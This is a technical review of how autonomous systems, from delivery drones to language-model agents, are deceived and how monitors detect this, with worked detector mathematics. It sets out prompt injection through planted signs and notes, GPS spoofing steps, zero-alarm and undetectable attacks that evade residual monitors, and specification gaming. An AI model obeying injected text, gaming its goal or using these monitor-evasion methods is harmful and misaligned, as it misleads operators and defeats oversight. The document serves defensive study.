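# How adversaries trick autonomous systems, and how tricked behaviour is detected and corrected in operation

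## What it means to trick an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts by itself within limits that people have set. The US Defense Science Board (2020), which independently advises the Secretary of Defense, defined such systems as physical or digital ones that "can act in accordance with delegated and bounded authority". This deliberately broad definition covers delivery drones, self-driving cars and ships that keep their own course. It also covers software agents, which here means language models that read material such as e-mails or web pages and use tools on somebody's behalf. The Board also counted single autonomous functions in systems that are not fully autonomous, since an attacker can target each one.

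The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defined autonomy more narrowly. It counted a system as autonomous only if it composes and selects its own courses of action, and as merely automated if it follows prescriptive rules with no room for deviation. The broader definition is more useful for studying deception, because even systems that make hardly any choices can be tricked. A false position will send a drone that flies a fixed list of waypoints to the wrong place just as surely as it would a more sophisticated one.

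The task force behind the 2020 report looked for government programmes on "counter autonomy", its name for anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission, from shooting it down to confusing its sensors or poisoning its data. It struggled to find any outside defence against drones. It complained specifically that the United States paid very little attention to countering other countries' systems while it hurried to field its own. But the term also covered protecting American systems against the same methods, and the task force asked for resilience guidelines and lifelong testing for them, so their protection had probably been neglected too. More than five years later, basic questions about software agents still seemed open. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards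 and Technology (NIST) asked developers what methods could detect a security incident after deployment, and how far anyone had got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

### From observation to action

An autonomous system, whether physical or software, runs a loop. It senses, estimates the current situation from the readings, decides and acts, and the action changes what it senses next. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described this kind of loop for fighter pilots as observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, applies the same four steps to software agents and lists ways to corrupt each one.

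Take an invented but ordinary delivery drone on its way to a back garden. Many times a second it reads a satellite receiver, motion sensors, a camera and a laser rangefinder. From these it estimates where it is, how high it is and what lies below, and then it picks a motor command. The rule that leads from what it observes to what it does is its policy. If $o_t$ stands for everything the drone has observed up to time $t$, and $a_t$ for its next action, then

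$$a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Engineers may write $\pi$ by hand, train it on examples, or chain several pieces together. In the usual chain a perception stage feeds a planning stage, which feeds a control stage. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, describe how an error in perception travels down this chain and can grow on the way, because people check little or nothing in between. Some newer systems map the camera image straight to a steering command, which leaves fewer intermediate results for anyone to inspect.

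In the simplest case, the adversary tricks the system by changing $o_t$ without changing $\pi$. The adversary looks for a false observation $o'_t$ such that $\pi(o'_t)$ is the action they want. Suppose a drone should hover over a doorstep, and an adversary shifts its measured position ten metres to the east. The policy corrects the apparent error by flying the drone ten metres west. The measured position now matches the target, but the drone is actually ten metres west of the doorstep and delivers the parcel to the neighbour's roof. The flight log records a small disturbance that the drone appears to have corrected.

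### Four ways into one delivery drone

The most direct method is to fake the signals that the system's sensors receive. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo, known together as GNSS, send radio signals that the drone's receiver uses to work out its position. A transmitter on the ground can imitate these signals. Sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real is called spoofing, and it leads the receiver to calculate the wrong position even though it is working correctly.

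An adversary can also exploit the learned model, which can misread a real scene even when the camera records it accurately. The philosopher David Danks, in an older essay for IEEE Spectrum, cited experiments in which a few pieces of tape made a car swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign, and others in which changes to single pixels made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle. A person looking at the same stop sign would see a stop sign with tape on it. Adversaries can also act earlier, by slipping bad examples into the model's training data. If the drone keeps learning in service, the adversary can stage misleading circumstances for it to learn from, which the Defense Science Board's 2016 study called "mis-training". The formula above fits this case only loosely, because the false observations now change $\pi$ itself, and the damage outlasts the attack.

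The drone receives its flight plan, maps, updates and reports from other aircraft through data links and software. Encryption and digital signatures can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the message is true. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars at a junction, where each competes to go first and a car with valid credentials could gain by sending false messages. Many machines also set their clocks by exchanging time-stamped messages, and an attacker can throw the clocks out of step by delaying some of these messages without altering their content. Attackers can exploit safety features too. The 2016 study warned about fail-safe and return-to-base modes, because anyone who can trigger the drone's rule for going home can stop the delivery without any other access.

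Finally, an adversary can put instructions in text or images that the system reads. Suppose an onboard language model reads delivery notes and signs, and a note on the gate asks couriers to leave parcels at number 14. The wording could be the same whether the customer or a thief at number 14 wrote it. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had written it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) steered a simulated drone's emergency landing with a misleading sign, without touching the aircraft or its software. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for malicious instructions in data that an agent takes in. The agent's own policy still picks the action in such cases, although the word "hijacking" suggests that someone else has seized the controls.

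### Manipulation and its look-alikes

An operator who finds a parcel on the wrong roof does not yet know why the drone left it there. Someone may have manipulated the drone by falsifying its observations, which led its own policy to deliver to the wrong place. Other causes would require different repairs.

In a takeover, the adversary gains direct command of a drone, for example with a stolen operator password or a forged software update, and the drone's original policy no longer controls it. The operator can fix this by shutting the intruder out and restoring the software, but new passwords would not help against a spoofed satellite signal.

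Jamming blocks a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. It can be just as dangerous as spoofing, but the receiver can detect the loss, and a drone can then fly more cautiously. A spoofed receiver, by contrast, reports a position as usual.

Accidental faults are harder to tell apart from manipulation, as the crashes of two Amazon MK30 delivery drones show. Both crashed on 16 December 2024 during tests at Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet, and the second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later. Faulty readings from the lidar, a laser rangefinder, had led the software to register a landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause given by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an improper altitude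 indication from a recent software update. Sources disagree about the role of the weather. Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, which was that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, but FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the final report found no rain in the area that day.

None of these accounts mentions an adversary, but the crash happened in the same way an attack could cause one. Stopping the motors after landing is a sensible rule, and it worked as its designers intended, but the altitude it relied on was wrong. The policy receives the same input whether a bug or an adversary produces the false altitude. Claims Journal also noted that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had carried. An independent second reading would have given the software a chance to detect a contradiction,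 whatever caused the error in the first reading.

The remaining candidate is misbehaviour that no adversary prompted. NIST's notice distinguishes this from attacks through adversarial data and from models with deliberately planted backdoors. Its example is specification gaming, where a model meets its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose. A drone trained to finish deliveries quickly might learn to drop parcels while still in the air. Its sensor readings would be accurate throughout, so a search for false inputs would find nothing. The fault would lie in $\pi$ or in the goal used to train it.

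Manipulation is hard to notice because the receiver, the estimator, the policy and the motors all still work as designed. As Raghavan and Schneier write in Schneier on Security, "The attack is indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation". In the 1990s, Libicki had already listed "semantic" attacks as a new form of conflict in *What Is Information Warfare?*, and judged it too soon to tell how effective they would be. In such an attack, the system keeps running and appears to work properly while its answers drift away from reality.

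Danks recommended keeping people in the loop because they might notice the trick, since tape on a sign rarely fools a person. He also acknowledged that this does not always work. Some sensors process data on the spot and pass on only a result, so nobody can check the original image, and in a fast-moving situation nobody has time to look. Hamad and Steinhorst conclude that a system with no human in the loop has to detect the attack itself.

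However, "indistinguishable" is accurate only for a component that has nothing but its own input to go on. A drone with a barometer, a camera and a satellite receiver has three partly independent measurements of its height, so an adversary who falsifies one may be exposed by the other two. Raghavan and Schneier allow for something like this when they contrast radar, which physics constrains, with text, which can contain any claim. Testing whether several sources can all be true at once is a consistency check. The Defense Science Board recommended much the same in 2016, when it proposed self-monitoring, redundancy and comparison with a baseline to identify spoofing. A software agent reading a single e-mail has far less to compare it with.

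### What "updating the policy" can mean

The obvious advice after detecting a manipulation is to update the policy, which can mean at least three things. To an engineer it means changing $\pi$, through new code or retraining. To the manager of a drone fleet it may mean changing an operating rule, such as where the drones may fly or which actions need a person's approval. To a legislator or regulator it means changing the law.

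All three came up around Amazon's drones. The company paused its experimental flights, which is a change of operating rule, and altered the aircraft software during the pause, though it said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for stopping, according to Claims Journal. After two drones later crashed into the same obstacle within minutes of each other, an association of aircraft owners and pilots urged the Federal Aviation Administration to be cautious, FLYING Magazine reported. The agency was then proposing new rules for commercial drones, called Part 108.

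The three kinds of change take different amounts of time. A company can ground its fleet in an afternoon. A new decision rule has to be tested first (the Pendleton drones fell while Amazon was testing an upgrade) and then installed on every machine. Hamad and Steinhorst note that many cheap devices can't receive updates over the air, and that a self-driving car contains 70 to 100 electronic control units with software from many suppliers. They also note that Stuxnet and WannaCry exploited flaws for which patches already existed. A law takes longer still, but it binds operators who would otherwise have done nothing. It is best to use "policy" on its own only for $\pi$.

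### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A detector is any device or procedure meant to raise an alarm when an attack is under way. It can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and false alarms matter more than people tend to expect. Suppose a detector on the delivery drone runs one check a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. A half-hour flight contains 1,800 checks, so if the checks are independent, about one flight in six will have at least one false alarm. If an adversary attacks one flight in 10,000 and the detector catches every attack, then over 10,000 flights the operator would see one flight with a real attack and roughly 1,650 with only false alarms.

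Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Raghavan and Schneier describe the same tradeoff for text, where a filter strict enough to stop malicious prompts also rejects legitimate instructions. How many errors of each kind an operator can tolerate depends on the situation. Hamad and Steinhorst observe that a compromised GPS receiver matters far more on a motorway than in a parked car. An adversary may also try to cause false alarms. The Defense Science Board's 2020 report listed making operators lose trust in a system among the ways to defeat it, and a false alarm on every sixth flight would erode that trust even without an adversary.

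Different kinds of evidence on deception and its detection support different conclusions. Mathematical theory can show that no detector of a given type could catch a certain manipulation, provided the real system resembles the model. Attack experiments establish that a deception works on a particular machine, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tries it. Researchers testing detectors can measure both false alarms and missed attacks, but only for the attacks they thought to include. Field records of false navigation signals show where and how much interference occurs, but rarely who caused it or why. Case reports can establish that a manipulation happened outside the laboratory, though they leave out the cases nobody noticed. Experiments on recovery and retraining show whether a system returns to safe behaviour after an alarm, and whether a changed policy still works when the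 attacker also changes. Official rules show what operators must do, but the required measures may not have been tested.

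## When theory says a manipulation can be detected

Some manipulations leave a trace in the data that a good enough detector will eventually pick up, and others leave none. Control theorists have worked out which manipulations can be detected in idealised systems. Most of these systems are linear, meaning that doubling a cause doubles its effect, which is only roughly true of a real drone.

### The residual

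Let $x_t$ be the true state of the delivery drone at step $t$, for instance its position and speed, and let $u_t$ be the command its policy sends to the motors. The usual linear model, with a term for an attack on the sensors, is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t + e_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state develops by itself, $B$ how commands change it, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The random terms $w_t$ and $v_t$ represent gusts and sensor noise. The last term, $e_t$, is what the adversary adds to the readings $y_t$, and its entries are zero for every sensor the adversary cannot reach.

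The drone's software never has direct access to $x_t$. It keeps an estimate $\hat{x}_t$, typically with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from the model and then corrects the estimate by part of the prediction error. That prediction error is the residual $r_t$:

$$r_t = y_t - C\hat{x}_t, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t + Lr_t$$

The gain $L$ sets how strongly the filter corrects. Writing $\tilde{x}_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ for the error in the estimate and substituting gives

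$$r_t = C\tilde{x}_t + v_t + e_t, \qquad \tilde{x}_{t+1} = (A - LC)\tilde{x}_t + w_t - Lv_t - Le_t$$

The attack therefore shifts the residual immediately, which a detector can pick up, but it also pulls the estimate towards the false measurement, which can cancel that shift later. Suppose a system estimates its position in one dimension, with $A = C = 1$ and a gain of 0.1, and a false signal moves the measured position ten metres east in a single jump. The residual is ten metres at the first reading, nine at the second and 8.1 at the third. At ten readings a second, it is indistinguishable from noise within a few seconds. The estimate is then ten metres wrong, and a detector switched on a minute later would not detect the attack.

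### How long an alarm takes

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. If the residuals without an attack are independent and normally distributed, and each is divided by its attack-free standard deviation, a threshold of 3 in either direction gives a false alarm with probability 0.0027 per sample, or one per 370 samples on average. With several sensors, the usual version is the chi-squared test, which compares $r_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} r_t$ with a threshold, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residuals without an attack.

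A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. It keeps one sum for each direction:

$$S^+_t = \max(0,\ S^+_{t-1} + r_t - k), \qquad S^-_t = \max(0,\ S^-_{t-1} - r_t - k)$$

The test raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit $h$. The reference value $k$ makes the sums fall back towards zero in normal operation. With $k = 0.25$ and $h$ just over 8, the test also gives about one false alarm per 370 samples.

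Now suppose an attack shifts the mean residual by half a standard deviation. The chance that a single residual crosses the threshold rises only to 0.0064, so the threshold test needs about 155 samples on average. The CUSUM gains 0.25 per sample and needs about 29. Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for CUSUM waiting times, reproduces these figures. For one direction the average wait is

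$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

where $\delta$ is the shift in the mean. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ gives 28.8 samples. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives about 740 for each direction, which makes 370 for the two together.

One false alarm per 370 samples sounds rare, but at ten samples a second it means one every 37 seconds. No operator would put up with that. The same formulas give the price of a quieter detector, again for a shift of half a standard deviation:

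| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Delay of threshold test | CUSUM limit $h$ | Delay of CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 seconds | 3.00 | 155 samples (16 seconds) | 8.0 | 29 samples (3 seconds) |
| 1 hour | 4.19 | about 8,800 samples (15 minutes) | 17.0 | 65 samples (6.5 seconds) |
| 1,000 hours | 5.55 | about 4.6 million samples (5 days) | 30.9 | 120 samples (12 seconds) |

For a fleet that flies 500 hours a day, one false alarm an hour means 500 a day, so the last row is the realistic one. In that row, the threshold test is useless against this attack, while the CUSUM takes only nine seconds longer than in the first row. The threshold test catches sudden jumps faster. At the loosest setting, it detects a shift of four standard deviations in 1.2 samples on average, against two or three for the CUSUM, so it makes sense to run both. The last row depends heavily on the assumption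 that residuals are independent and normally distributed. Real sensor errors come in bursts and include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so an engineer would have to set the limits from recorded flights.

The owner of the parcel cares about how far the drone strays before the alarm. Suppose one standard deviation is one metre and the gain is still 0.1. An adversary who increases the false offset at the right pace can hold the mean residual at half a metre, which pulls the estimate away from the true position by five centimetres per sample. With one false alarm an hour, the drone is about three metres off course when the CUSUM raises its alarm and some 440 metres off when the threshold test does. A smaller shift lets the adversary take the drone further before the CUSUM detects it. If the shift is a twentieth of a standard deviation, even a CUSUM retuned for it needs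 almost five minutes, and by then the drone is 14 metres off course.

An adversary who knows the limit and controls the readings exactly can avoid alarms altogether. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) calls these zero-alarm attacks and calculates how far they can push a system under each type of detector. It finds that detectors that use past data limit the attacks more than the single-sample test does, and illustrates this with simulations of a chemical reactor. For the delivery drone, for example, a threshold of 3 lets the adversary hold every residual just below three metres, which moves the drone by about three metres a second. Under the first CUSUM, the adversary can hold the residual at only 0.25 metres after an initial burst, so the drone still moves, but at 25 centimetres a second, a twelfth of the speed.

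### Attacks that no monitor can detect

All these delays are for particular tests, and a better test might shorten them. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked which attacks would escape every test. In their noise-free model, an attack is undetectable if the system, starting from some state $x_1$ and under attack, produces exactly the same readings as it would from some other state $x_2$ without an attack. More computing power doesn't help, because any procedure that takes the readings as its input must return the same result in both cases.

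If a drone's only source of position is a satellite receiver that reports a position ten metres too far east from the moment of take-off, its records match those of an unmanipulated flight that began ten metres further east. The records alone therefore cannot reveal the manipulation. An operator who knows the location of the depot where the drone took off can tell the two flights apart, but only because that knowledge serves as an additional measurement.

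For a linear system there is an exact condition. Let $K$ be the set of channels the adversary controls, with $B_K$ describing their effect on the state and $D_K$ their effect on the readings. In the ordinary case, an undetectable attack through these channels exists if and only if some number $s$, some state direction $x \neq 0$ and some mix of attack signals $g$ satisfy

$$(sI - A)x = B_K g, \qquad Cx + D_K g = 0$$

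The first equation means that the system can move along $x$ at the growth rate $s$ under the attack. The second means that this movement and the attack cancel out, so the sensor readings do not change. When $s$ is positive, the hidden movement grows without limit.

Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish static monitors, which check each set of readings by itself, from dynamic ones, which also use a model of how readings should follow one another. Static monitors cannot detect attacks on the physical state, because each set of readings is still physically possible. Far fewer attacks can evade dynamic monitors. Engineers can also calculate the smallest number of channels that an undetectable attack needs. If one channel is enough, the system needs another sensor. The researchers built an undetectable attack that steals water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal network, and another that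 destabilises a model power grid.

Any attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it. Noise also lets an adversary hide other attacks by making their signals resemble the normal noise.

### How many sensors may be false

After a detector raises an alarm, the drone still has to determine its position. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) examines when software can recover the true state even though an adversary has corrupted up to $q$ of the $p$ sensors. It assumes that the corrupted readings can take any value, that the set of corrupted sensors is fixed but unknown to the software, and that there is no noise.

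Recovery from $T$ readings is possible if and only if every nonzero vector $z$ satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two candidate states, and $\mathrm{supp}$ gives the sensors whose readings would differ between them. For any two states, at least $2q + 1$ sensors must therefore be able to tell them apart. Suppose only $2q$ sensors can distinguish a drone at the doorstep from one over the neighbour's roof. An adversary can corrupt $q$ of them so that they indicate the roof, while the other $q$ correctly indicate the doorstep. The readings would be the same if the drone were over the roof and the adversary had corrupted the other $q$.

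Recovery is therefore never possible once half the sensors are corrupted. With three sensors for height, such as the barometer, camera and satellite receiver mentioned earlier, software can correct one false reading. With four it can still correct only one, and with five it can correct two. Detecting false readings is easier than correcting them. If two of the three height sensors are false and agree with each other, their disagreement with the third still shows that something is wrong, but not which reading to believe. Pasqualetti and colleagues found the same factor of two between detecting an attack and tracing it. An attack on $k$ channels that nobody can trace to its source exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ channels exists.

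Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems reach the maximum, meaning they tolerate any number of false sensors below half. "Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. An engineered system has many entries that are exactly zero, because a barometer, for example, does not respond to sideways movement, so such a system may tolerate fewer false sensors. A drone with a barometer, a laser rangefinder and a satellite receiver has three sensors, but only one of them measures horizontal position, so the drone cannot correct a false horizontal reading. Sensors therefore need to be counted separately for each quantity that matters.

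The best possible method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data, which becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues replaced this search with a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly, but it succeeds only under a stricter condition. They also showed that if any controller can stabilise the system despite the corrupted sensors, the readings already contain enough information to recover the true state.

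Keeping a system safe may require less than stabilizing it. For example, a drone that cannot tell which of two positions is real can still climb if climbing is safe from both. More recent theory has moved towards safety. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) aims to keep a linear system safe under severe attacks without prohibitive computation.

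### Replayed data and the random test signal

The adversary in these theorems knows the system perfectly. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied a much less capable one, who records the sensor readings and later plays them back while interfering with the machine. This attacker needs no model of the system, only a period in which little changes. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a University of California talk on this work, compares the method to burglars looping old security camera footage.

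Whether the residual exposes a replay depends on the controller. Suppose the policy is $u_t = F\hat{x}_t$, so that the estimate develops as

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = (A + BF - LC)\hat{x}_t + Ly_t$$

During the replay, the filter receives the same readings as it did $\tau$ steps earlier. The matrix $M = A + BF - LC$ therefore multiplies the difference between the current estimate and the one from $\tau$ steps earlier at every step. If $M$ is stable, this difference shrinks to zero and the residuals converge to the earlier, normal ones. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the chi-squared test "completely useless" in this case. If $M$ is unstable, the difference grows until it triggers an alarm, but few engineers would choose an unstable matrix just to detect replays.

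Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was to add a small random signal $\phi_t$, called a physical watermark, to every command. A real drone wobbles slightly in response, and its sensors register the wobble. The recording contains the response to an earlier signal, so the residual grows. The wobble also makes the drone fly less precisely, and *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between lost precision and the detection rate.

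The watermark may also help to tell attacks from faults, which would be useful to someone investigating a drone crash. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) pairs the chi-squared test with a second detector that checks whether the watermark is present in the readings. In simulations of a faulty sensor, averaged over 500 trials, the chi-squared test raised an alarm but the second detector did not, because a faulty sensor still responds to the real movement.

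A watermark works only against adversaries who overwrite the data. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a test signal such as a watermark does not affect whether undetectable attacks exist, and that an adversary can design one without knowing the signal. In a linear system, the effects of the attack and the watermark add up. If the adversary leaves the true readings in place and adds a carefully chosen error, the response to the watermark remains intact, and the second detector would classify the attack as a fault. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* reports a similar limit in Mo and Sinopoli's scheme, which catches adversaries who only eavesdrop but fails against those who also infer the system's model from the data they intercept. A watermark is still worth having, because the adversary then needs a model and live access rather than just a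 recording.

### Stealth as a rate of information

Few adversaries are perfectly stealthy, so it helps to measure how stealthy an attack is. Russo and Proutiere (2021) argued in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* that the size of a change has no fixed relation to its detectability. A tiny change can be obvious if it makes the system move in a way that physics rules out, and a large one can be missed if the system is already noisy. Research on learned policies had long used size as a stand-in for stealth, assuming that a small change to an image or a command would go unnoticed.

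They model the system as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state $s'$ depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. Call this normal distribution $P(s,a)$, and let $P^\phi(s,a)$ be the distribution under an attack $\phi$. A policy $\pi$ under this attack has the information rate

$$I(\pi,\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\phi(s,a),\ P(s,a)\big)\right]$$

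where the average runs over the states and actions that occur during the attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one observation provides, on average, that it came from the first distribution and not the second. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if $I(\pi,\phi) \le \epsilon$.

The definition is useful because $I$ governs the delay. If a detector may raise a false alarm only once per $\bar{T}$ samples on average, then as $\bar{T}$ grows its worst-case average delay is at least about

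$$\frac{\ln \bar{T}}{I}$$

and CUSUM reaches this bound in the limit. No other detector, however elaborate, can beat it there.

The drone example agrees with this result. For residuals with unit variance and a shift of $\delta$, the information rate is $\delta^2/2$, which is 0.125 for half a standard deviation. Each tenfold cut in false alarms should therefore add $8 \ln 10$, or about 18 samples, to the delay, and the CUSUM column in the table above grows at this rate. The formula is exact only in the limit of rare false alarms. At one false alarm per 370 samples, it gives a delay of 47 samples, but the CUSUM needs only 29. In the same limit, an adversary who halves the shift quadruples the delay.

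Russo and Proutiere studied an adversary who changes the action after the policy has chosen it, so their experiments are closer to takeover than to manipulation. In one experiment, they simulated a warehouse policy that orders stock under uncertain demand. They compared an attack that limited the size of each change with one that limited the information rate, both tuned to do similar damage. The attack that limited the information rate took roughly three times as long to detect. It was also random, and random attacks beat predictable ones in their linear example too.

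The paper also gives a reason to invest in detection. Its upper bound on the damage depends on how differently the system responds to different actions, not on the policy that chooses the actions. The paper suggests that a robust policy may therefore not always exist, in which case the defender has to notice the attack instead. For a given amount of damage, the defender can also approximate the least detectable attack and compare policies by how well they would expose it.

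### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, applied the idea to falsified observations, which is manipulation proper. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of everything a policy observes and does over a whole run without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution when an adversary $\nu$ supplies the observations. An attack is $\epsilon$-illusory if it minimises the policy's reward subject to

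$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, the attack is perfect. The observations follow exactly the same distribution as unmanipulated ones, so even an ideal test does no better than random guessing.

A one-step example shows how a perfect attack can do harm. A system starts in state 1 with probability one third and in state 2 with probability two thirds, and the right action depends on the state. An adversary who always reports the wrong state fools the policy every time, but state 1 then appears twice as often as it should. If the adversary instead lies every time the true state is 1 and half the time when it is 2, the reported states keep their normal frequencies, and the policy is still wrong in two cases out of three.

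Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and running with two simple legged bodies (HalfCheetah and Hopper). The defender used a learned anomaly detector with a CUSUM rule, tuned to raise false alarms in 3% of clean runs. For the perfect attack, they used the symmetry of the tasks. The policy received a mirror image of the true starting position, followed by a simulation of how the mirrored system would respond to its actions. In CartPole, the real pole falls because the policy is responding to the simulated one.

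Each cell below gives the policy's average reward, followed by the share of runs in which the detector raised an alarm. The conventional attack is learned, with no limit on how detectable it can be.

| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | $\epsilon$-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500; 3.2% | 9; 100% | 11; 3.7% | 30; 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189; 3.2% | −1,387; 100% | −980; 3.6% | −1,205; 3.0% |
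| HalfCheetah | 2,595; 3.1% | −1,644; 100% | −241; 0% | 6; 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958; 2.8% | −762; 95.6% | −261; 1.6% | 679; 3.1% |

The detector caught nearly every conventional attack, but flagged the perfect ones no more often than clean runs. Stealth limited the damage an adversary could do, by an amount that varied a lot by task. On the cart it reduced the damage very little, whereas on Hopper the perfect attack took away less than a third of the reward.

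The perfect attacks are mathematically impossible to detect. The $\epsilon$-illusory attacks escaped one particular detector, to which Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted the attack's strength, so a different detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, the detector raised an alarm in 3.1% of clean runs but 0% of attacked runs, so the attacked data were probably too regular, and a test for unusually regular data might have caught them.

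Making the policy itself more robust helped mainly against small changes. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the observations, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% when the adversary could make only small changes, but by 15% when it could make larger ones. Training the policy against an adversary gave average improvements of 10% and 8% respectively.

Ten university students also watched short videos of the cart and the pendulum, and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory clip. They marked over 80% of the conventional attacks, 32% of the illusory ones and 34% of the clean videos. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference between illusory attacks and clean videos, because it had only ten participants, some clips were only ten frames long, and a third of the clean videos were marked as suspicious. Still, the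 result suggests that a human supervisor may not notice attacks that the software misses.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better anomaly detectors and for policies that use them, but they doubt that software defences will be enough. They also want designers to harden the channels that carry observations.

### What the adversary has to know and control

The impossibility results assume a very capable adversary. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the system's matrices and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the adversary knows how the environment responds to actions and can practise against the policy beforehand. Their perfect attack also replaces every observation from the first step onwards. Someone beside a road with a radio transmitter knows much less and has to guess the drone's mass, its filter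 settings and the wind, and each wrong guess shows up in the residual.

The defender also needs an accurate model. If the operator models the drone poorly, residuals are large even in normal operation, so the limits have to be loose and the adversary's mistakes go unnoticed. Keeping the model secret is not a dependable defence either, since an adversary can buy a drone of the same type and study it. For software agents the residual has no direct counterpart, because no equation predicts what the next e-mail should contain.

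Of these assumptions, a designer can do most about the adversary's control of the channels. A perfect illusory attack must match the joint statistics of everything the policy observes. Suppose the cart had a simple tilt switch that the adversary could not reach. The switch would trip when the real pole fell, and the false readings would no longer fit. The only perfect attacks left would be those in which the secure channel carries no information about what the adversary is falsifying. This is another form of the condition given by Fawzi and colleagues.

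The second channel can be imprecise. Suppose the drone that the patient adversary drew 14 metres off course in almost five minutes also had a camera that matched the ground against a map, with a typical error of five metres. The software would compare the camera readings with the position estimate but not use them to calculate it, so the slow drift would not affect them. By the time the CUSUM on the satellite residual would have raised its alarm, the camera readings would disagree with the estimate by nearly three standard deviations, and a CUSUM on that disagreement would have raised the alarm much earlier. Going slowly would no longer help the adversary, because the comparison depends on the total error and not on how fast it grows.

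All this requires that the adversary cannot reach both channels by the same route. A GPS receiver and a Galileo receiver count as one channel if a single ground transmitter can imitate both systems' signals.

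## Attack experiments on drones and vehicles

Researchers have tried many of these manipulations on real drones, ships and driving software. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for review papers in computer security.) They note that a false reading does harm only if it survives all the processing between the sensor and the motors, and that much of the research tests a single component. The satellite navigation trials went further than most because the experimenters watched a real machine move.

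### How a false satellite signal captures a receiver

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code along with the time and its orbit. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming one. The shift gives the signal's travel time, and with four satellites the receiver can calculate its position and correct its own clock. After that, it only has to follow small changes in the alignment, using a process called a tracking loop.

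Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* why civil GPS signals are easy to imitate. The specification is public, the data in the signal are predictable, and nothing in the signal proves who sent it. Military GPS codes are designed to be unpredictable.

A careful adversary uses a spoofer that receives the real signals, calculates what they look like at the target's antenna and broadcasts matching copies, at first too faint to have any effect. The spoofer then raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger than the originals. The receiver's tracking loops now follow the copies, but the reported position stays correct because the copies still indicate the right place. The adversary then starts to shift the copies' timing. Delaying them all equally would only set the receiver's clock wrong, so each copy needs a different shift, chosen to keep the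 set consistent with a single false position. The signals travel 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so tiny shifts are enough. The reported position drifts away smoothly, without the jump that would produce a large residual.

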